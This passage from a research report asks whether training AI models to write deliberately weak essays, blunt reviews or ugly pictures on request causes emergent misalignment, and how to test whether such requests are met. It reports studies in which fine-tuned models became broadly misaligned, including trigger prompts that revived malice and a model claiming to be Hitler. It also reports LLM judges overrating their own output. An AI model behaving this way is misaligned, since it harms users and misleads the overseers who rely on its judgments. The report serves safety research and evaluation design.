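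Of these experiments, this one is closest to the novelist's request, but the users had asked for facts, not bad language, and the data included no criticism. A judge that scores rudeness as malice would also overstate the harm from training a model to write blunt reviews.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang and colleagues compared models' internal activity before and after such training and found a pattern associated with a toxic persona that could predict whether a model would become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* gives a reason why the change is broad. A model can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient way to fit the same data.

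An experiment by Betley and colleagues supports the idea that character matters. They fine-tuned a base model on insecure code and varied only the label on the speaker who wrote it. The model gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the label was "assistant" and 5.6% of the time when it was "User_2". Training on a villain's dialogue may therefore be safer if the data make clear that the villain is speaking, although the experiment did not test fictional characters.

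Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a wholesale change of persona. They used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar each test prompt was to the training data. The less similar the prompt, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Changing the form of the data also reduced misalignment, by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same. For example, they rewrote a sentence expressing a taste for recorder solos as a small Python function that returns it, and made similar changes to medical advice and insecure code. If they are right, any harm from training on C-grade essays should appear mainly in requests that resemble the teacher's. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with code.

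### Inoculation prompting

If training on bad behaviour harms a model because nothing in the prompt explains that behaviour, a developer can add the explanation. In a method Tan and colleagues call inoculation prompting, the developer adds a short instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the unwanted trait. The trait is then mostly absent when people use the model without that instruction.

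In the simplest demonstration, a model trained on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters learned both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals.

Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Suppose a model would write a particular clumsy sentence with probability 0.001 after an ordinary essay request, but 0.2 after a request for C-grade work. The training loss on that sentence, −log p, is 6.9 without the grade in the prompt and 1.6 with it. Including the grade therefore leaves much less loss for training to reduce, and so less pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. However, the model must already associate the instruction with the trait. "You are Alice" worked against a habit of answering in German,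 but only after the researchers had taught the model that Alice speaks German. A request for C-grade work might likewise offer little protection if the model hasn't learned what C-grade work looks like.

On Woodruff's data, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced the misalignment, even though it was a poor description of the unusual tastes in the data, such as a liking for recorder solos. The model also kept these unusual tastes when the instruction was removed. Offered pairs such as *The Godfather* and *Sharknado*, or the smell of roses and the smell of sewage, it still chose the unpopular option much more often than a model that had not been trained on this data.

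In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (June 2026) compared inoculation with other methods on the same data. Mixing in the original GPT-4.1's answers to questions about itself reduced misalignment more than inoculation did, and combining the two worked best. But the model trained with both learned less of the unpopular taste, though its preferences were still less mainstream than the original model's. They checked this for the combination, so inoculation may not be the cause. A defence that works partly by teaching less of the unusual material is less useful to a developer who wants the model to learn it.

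Particular prompts can also bring back misbehaviour after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then replaced it with harmless instructions. Telling the model to be direct and honest produced misaligned answers, and a prompt beginning "You tell it like it is" produced especially many. Neither had this effect on the original model, and both resemble a novelist's request for bluntness. In another test, they trained models on answers that fit Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Some of the models later claimed to be Hitler even when told never to adopt unexpected characters, if the question had the same unusual format as the training data. By analogy, training on requests for C-grade essays could affect how a model answers requests for A-grade ones. However, the results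 varied widely between training runs, and a differently worded instruction led to much less of this misbehaviour.

Training does less harm if the model writes its own examples. Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious mistakes, then trained it on those answers with the same instruction in place. Misalignment appeared only when they repeated the exact instruction, and then in about 12% of answers, compared with 22% for a version trained on another model's mistakes. This creates a dilemma in the teacher's case, because the best guide to what a C looks like is real pupils' essays, which the model didn't write.

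Ordinary training data also dilute the effect. When the same researchers mixed one part normal conversation with nine parts insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was still 25% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format. C-grade essays would make up a tiny share of a commercial model's training, so broad damage seems unlikely. A problem confined to similar requests would be easier to miss, however.

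### Having a taste and serving a request

In Woodruff's conversations, a user asks what the assistant likes, and it says it likes out-of-tune recorders. No user asks for bad music. Woodruff's training changed the model's default behaviour, whereas the satirist needs a steerable model that draws an ugly tycoon when told to and still draws attractive people for everyone else. The difference can lie entirely in the prompts, because the same ugly portrait could be the answer to "Draw what you find beautiful" or to "Draw a man who is badly lit and has bad skin".

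Woodruff's 15.9% therefore doesn't estimate the risk of teaching a model to serve such requests. Nor do the results from the inoculated models, because their instruction asked for malice and they kept the unpopular tastes even without that instruction. The classroom control is a better guide. It suggests that an explicit request prevents most of the broad harm, though it may not prevent every side effect. OpenAI rewarded its playful Nerdy personality only when the prompt called for it, but mentions of goblins still spread to other conversations.

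No known experiment has trained a model to produce ugliness, mediocrity or harshness on request and then tested its wider behaviour. The nearest ones used insecure code for a class and wrong answers to trivia questions. One reader of Woodruff's note proposed a closer version, in which the user explicitly asks for a taste that most people dislike, but this still concerns what the assistant likes. Do and colleagues have trained small Qwen models to write pupils' essays to a requested score, and someone could ask these models the eight standard questions, both in their original wording and reworded as a teacher's request.

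## Evaluation remedies: testing whether the requester got what was asked for

A developer who tries any of these remedies needs to check whether it worked. The usual way to compare two models is to show people, or an LLM judge, an output from each and ask which is better. Judges who don't see the request will mostly prefer the model that didn't follow the teacher's request, and judges who do see it may still favor general appeal over the request. Either way, the developer gets only a win rate, which doesn't show whether the winner did what was asked.

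### Judges with preferences of their own

Automatic judges add their own preferences. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts. To remove easy clues, both texts in each pair are grammatical, factually sound and roughly matched for length. Trained annotators rated one as better written. Four standard reward models, which output only a score, picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Fourteen language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Three other reward models, which write out their reasoning before scoring, reached 57%, 63% and 82% on the English pairs. Two of the standard models have almost identical English scores in every genre, probably because of a copying error, but even replacing one of them with a score of 65% would raise the standard models' average only to 55%.

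The researchers conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors. If so, they can't do much to push a model towards fine writing, but they could still push it away from the mistakes that the teacher's essay needs. WritingPreferenceBench wouldn't reveal this problem. Its annotators gave top marks for creativity and stylistic flair and low marks for correct but formulaic text, so a perfect notice about the water would probably get 1 out of 3.

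In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on feedback, which is closer to the novelist's review. OpenAI's o1 wrote comments on 90 students' explanations of short programs, and nine teaching assistants wrote 270 comments on the same explanations. Three researchers scored all 360 comments without knowing who had written them, and o1 scored them using the same marking scheme. It marked its own comments higher than the researchers did, and the assistants' comments lower. Agreement on the total score, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.55 to 0.58 between pairs of researchers but 0.31 to 0.41 between a researcher and o1. The researchers had practised together first, which may explain part of the gap. They also rated o1's comments above those of seven of the nine assistants, so o1 exaggerated an advantage that the researchers had found too.

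A different model may be no better as a judge. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges favour predictable text, whoever wrote it. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a blind test in which an LLM judge favoured machine-written stories and its scores differed from human raters' on all 11 aspects of creativity. This bias would work against the teacher, since the judge might mark an essay down for the odd mistakes a real pupil makes.

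Telling the judge what the requester wanted may not be enough. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criteria for judging answers to medical questions but left the answers unchanged, so every verdict should have flipped. The judge, a small Qwen model, changed its verdict on only 17% of one model's answers and 32% of another's. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand.

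Judges also have trouble when criteria conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests whether judges decline to name a winner, as they should, when each output is better on a different criterion. Six judges handled every clear-cut comparison correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, depending on the judge. The teacher's request creates this kind of conflict, so collecting separate scores for match and appeal is safer than asking for an overall winner.

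### Measuring steerability directly

Some tests, including those of rough pictures and fictional villains, score an output against what the user specified. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 questions that go against patterns in training data, including requests for deliberately flawed text and for wrong answers. On the 43 English questions about flawed text, OpenAI's o3 scored 88% and GPT-4.1 scored 45%. On requests for wrong answers, scores ranged from 94% for o3-mini to zero for DeepSeek-V3.1. These models date from 2025, but the best scores show that a finished model can follow many such requests.

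The researchers blame supervised fine-tuning for the failures, though they didn't test any base models. They raised their LLM judge's accuracy from 88% to 98% by choosing a model and instructions to suit each type of question. However, verifying a deliberate flaw is easier than verifying that a piece of work could pass for a C.

A model may be capable of an output that users can't get from it. To isolate this problem, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) asked people to reproduce pictures that image models had already made, using the same model that made each one (*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*). Across ten models, 277 people made five attempts at each of 554 pictures. Other people said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the results. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

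Unclear prompts don't fully explain these failures. In 62% of cases, judges thought the user's last prompt described the goal picture better than it described the picture the model made from it. The goal pictures came from ordinary captions, but researchers could instead use an ugly portrait the model had already drawn and have satirists prompt the model to reproduce it. If the satirists failed, the model's inability to draw such a portrait would be an unlikely explanation.

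Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, also measure changes the user didn't ask for. They treat a text as a point whose coordinates are traits such as reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the target and ẑ the model's rewrite. They split the error, e = z* − ẑ, into a part along the requested change and a part at right angles to it:

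$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{|e_{\parallel}|}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert},\qquad \text{side effects}=\frac{\lVert e_{\perp}\rVert}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert}$$

Suppose the manager wants to lower a notice's reading difficulty from 0.6 to 0.2 while keeping its formality at 0.7. The model lowers the difficulty only to 0.3, and formality drops to 0.4. The difficulty missed its target by 0.1 out of a requested change of 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.25. The text moved a straight-line distance of 0.42, and the unrequested change in formality was 0.3, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71.

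That is close to the best median score of any model in the study, 0.72 for Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models came closer to the target on the requested traits, but their side effects were nearly as large as smaller models'. Llama 3.3 also did worse on requests that went against the usual correlations. Its median distance from the target was 0.40 when reading difficulty and formality had to change in the same direction, and 0.54 when they had to change in opposite directions. Deliberately unappealing outputs often need unusual combinations, such as a severe but courteous review or a correctly spelled essay with a bad argument.

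Chang and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on this kind of task. Rewarding it only for changing the requested trait by the right amount raised its average side-effect score from 0.15 to 0.37. When they instead rewarded closeness to the whole target, side effects were almost unchanged at 0.16 and the total error fell from 0.30 to 0.12. A developer who measures only the requested trait could therefore mistake the model trained with the first reward for a clear improvement.

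### A protocol for one C-grade essay

A developer could combine these methods to test a single request. Suppose the teacher wants a 300-word essay that argues for school uniforms and deserves 3 marks out of 6.

1. Collect real essays on the same question that examiners gave a 3. Measure the quality of their argument and organisation, their sentence structure and their errors of each type. Set some essays aside for the judges.
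2. Run three prompts many times. One doesn't mention a mark, one asks for a 6 and one asks for a 3. The first measures the default. As in Dierking and colleagues' test, the model counts as steerable only if it follows both of the opposite instructions. Otherwise a model that always wrote badly would pass.
3. Measure how far each essay written for a 3 is from the real ones.
4. Check the traits that the teacher didn't ask to change. The essay should still be about 300 words long, answer the question and support uniforms.
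5. Give the request and a mixture of real and artificial essays to examiners who train markers for a living, without saying who wrote which. Ask them to mark each essay, guess whether a pupil wrote it and say whether they would use it in training. Have them score its general quality separately.
6. Repeat the test on the base model and on each later version, giving every version the same real essays as examples.

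For the third step, one simple measure is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{x_k-\mu_k}{s_k}\right)^2}$$

Here x_k is the essay's value on trait k, μ_k and s_k are the average and standard deviation of that trait among the real essays, and K is the number of traits. The average of D² for the real essays is 1, so a model's essays should also have a typical D of about 1. A much higher D means they are unlike the real ones. If D is always close to zero, the model keeps writing the average C-grade essay.

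The examiners both mark the essays and guess who wrote them, because an essay can deserve the right mark and still look fake. In one of Wolfe and Barber's methods, a model rewrote real essays sentence by sentence, keeping the same number and kind of errors. The rewrites received almost the same average marks as the originals, but raters recognised 74% of the rewrites as artificial.

People who don't need the essay are poor substitutes for examiners when judging it. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) had two annotators re-examine 50 pairs of answers to subjective questions from a public voting site. The annotators found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases, although users had usually preferred one. An outsider might likewise accept two weak essays when only one would help a marker learn anything about the grade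 boundary.

*Spectrum Tuning* offers a precedent for the comparison with the base model. The researchers gave base and instruction-tuned models the same examples, tried three prompt formats with the tuned models and kept the best result. The tuned models were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. They were worse in only 2 of 24 on ordinary tests of ability, so the decline was not general. The prompt asking for a 6 provides a similar control in the teacher's case.

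### How a popular model can fail

The figures in this table are invented. They compare two models on 1,000 prompts, 50 of which ask for deliberately weak work, and then on the teacher's essay.

| Invented result | Real essays marked 3 | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on the 950 ordinary prompts | – | 570 | 380 |
| Wins on the other 50, judges not shown the request | – | 45 | 5 |
| Wins on the other 50, judges shown the request | – | 5 | 45 |
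| Average mark when asked for a 6 | – | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Average mark when asked for a 3 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Typical distance from real essays (D) | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Correct length, topic and position | – | 97% | 94% |
| Examiners think a pupil wrote it | 75% | 20% | 65% |

Model P wins 61.5% of all comparisons when the judges can't see the requests for weak work, and still wins 57.5% when they can. Showing judges the requests stops them from rewarding P's failure, but readers can't see that failure unless the developer reports those 50 prompts separately. The failure is obvious in the essay test, where P follows the length instruction and argues for the right side, but its essays deserve nearly 5 marks and most examiners can tell that no pupil wrote them.

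The earlier versions could then help locate the cause. Suppose, again with invented figures, that every version of P gets the same five real essays. The base model's essays average 3.3 marks. The average rises to 4.4 after supervised fine-tuning and 4.6 in the finished model. Most of the drift would then have come from the example answers, before preference tuning. If the base model had also averaged 4.6, lack of skill would be a more likely explanation.

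### Objections to the test

Such a test costs more than counting votes. Vafa and colleagues paid people about $13 an hour for surveys that typically took 9 to 15 minutes, so the 277 people who wrote prompts probably cost less than $1,000. Examiners, editors and cartoonists charge more, and each kind of request needs its own specialists. To save money, a developer could have specialists judge a small sample, use their judgments to check an LLM judge, and leave the rest to the LLM. The LLM judge should also switch its choice between two essays when the request changes from an essay that would score 3 to one that would score 6.

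Some automatic judges may be good enough to check whether an output matches the request. Jia and colleagues trained a small reward model that picked the answer matching a stated criterion 97% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1. *RewardAnything* includes RABench, a benchmark for this ability. But a judge that can apply a preference for short answers may still be unable to recognize a C-grade argument.

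Real examples of bad work can be scarce. Wolfe and Barber used a state test taken by thousands of pupils, but a developer is unlikely to find a similar archive of merciless reviews or ugly satirical portraits. Even essays are scarce at some marks. In *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, artificial and real essays differed most in their mix of errors at the top and bottom of the scale, where there were fewest essays, so some of the difference may be due to chance. With only five real essays, D would be too unreliable to use, and the developer would have to rely on the examiners.

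People also disagree about what deserves a 3, and probably more about what is harsh or ugly. When Wolfe and Barber had expert raters re-mark real essays on a four-point scale, the raters gave the same mark to 92% of the essays originally marked 4 but only 54% of those marked 3. It would be unfair to expect a model to write essays that earn a given mark more reliably than examiners agree on that mark.

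A novelist can reduce the ambiguity by asking whether to approach agents now and specifying that the answer should contain no encouragement and no personal insults. Where people do want different things, the developer can report a result for each meaning instead of averaging them. Jia and colleagues' leaderboard does this. Its ranking of models for users who want long answers is nearly the reverse of its ranking for users who want short ones (a correlation of −0.83).

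Developers may also train their models to pass the test by adding surface errors to a good essay. Yang and colleagues' measure for simulated language learners compares the rate of each type of error in real and artificial essays. If one has 4 spelling mistakes per 100 words and the other has 5, the score is 0.8. This is better than comparing the wording, since a fluent essay can share many words with a poor one, but a polished essay with the right number of mistakes added would still get full marks. Similarly, a developer could remove the surplus spelling and capitalisation errors that Do and colleagues found in Claude's essays without making the argument weaker.

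One defence is to correct the spelling, grammar and capitals in every essay, real and artificial, and have a second group of examiners mark the corrected versions. A real C-grade essay will still have a weak argument, so its mark should rise only a little. If the artificial essays' marks rise much more, the model has written good essays and then added errors to them.
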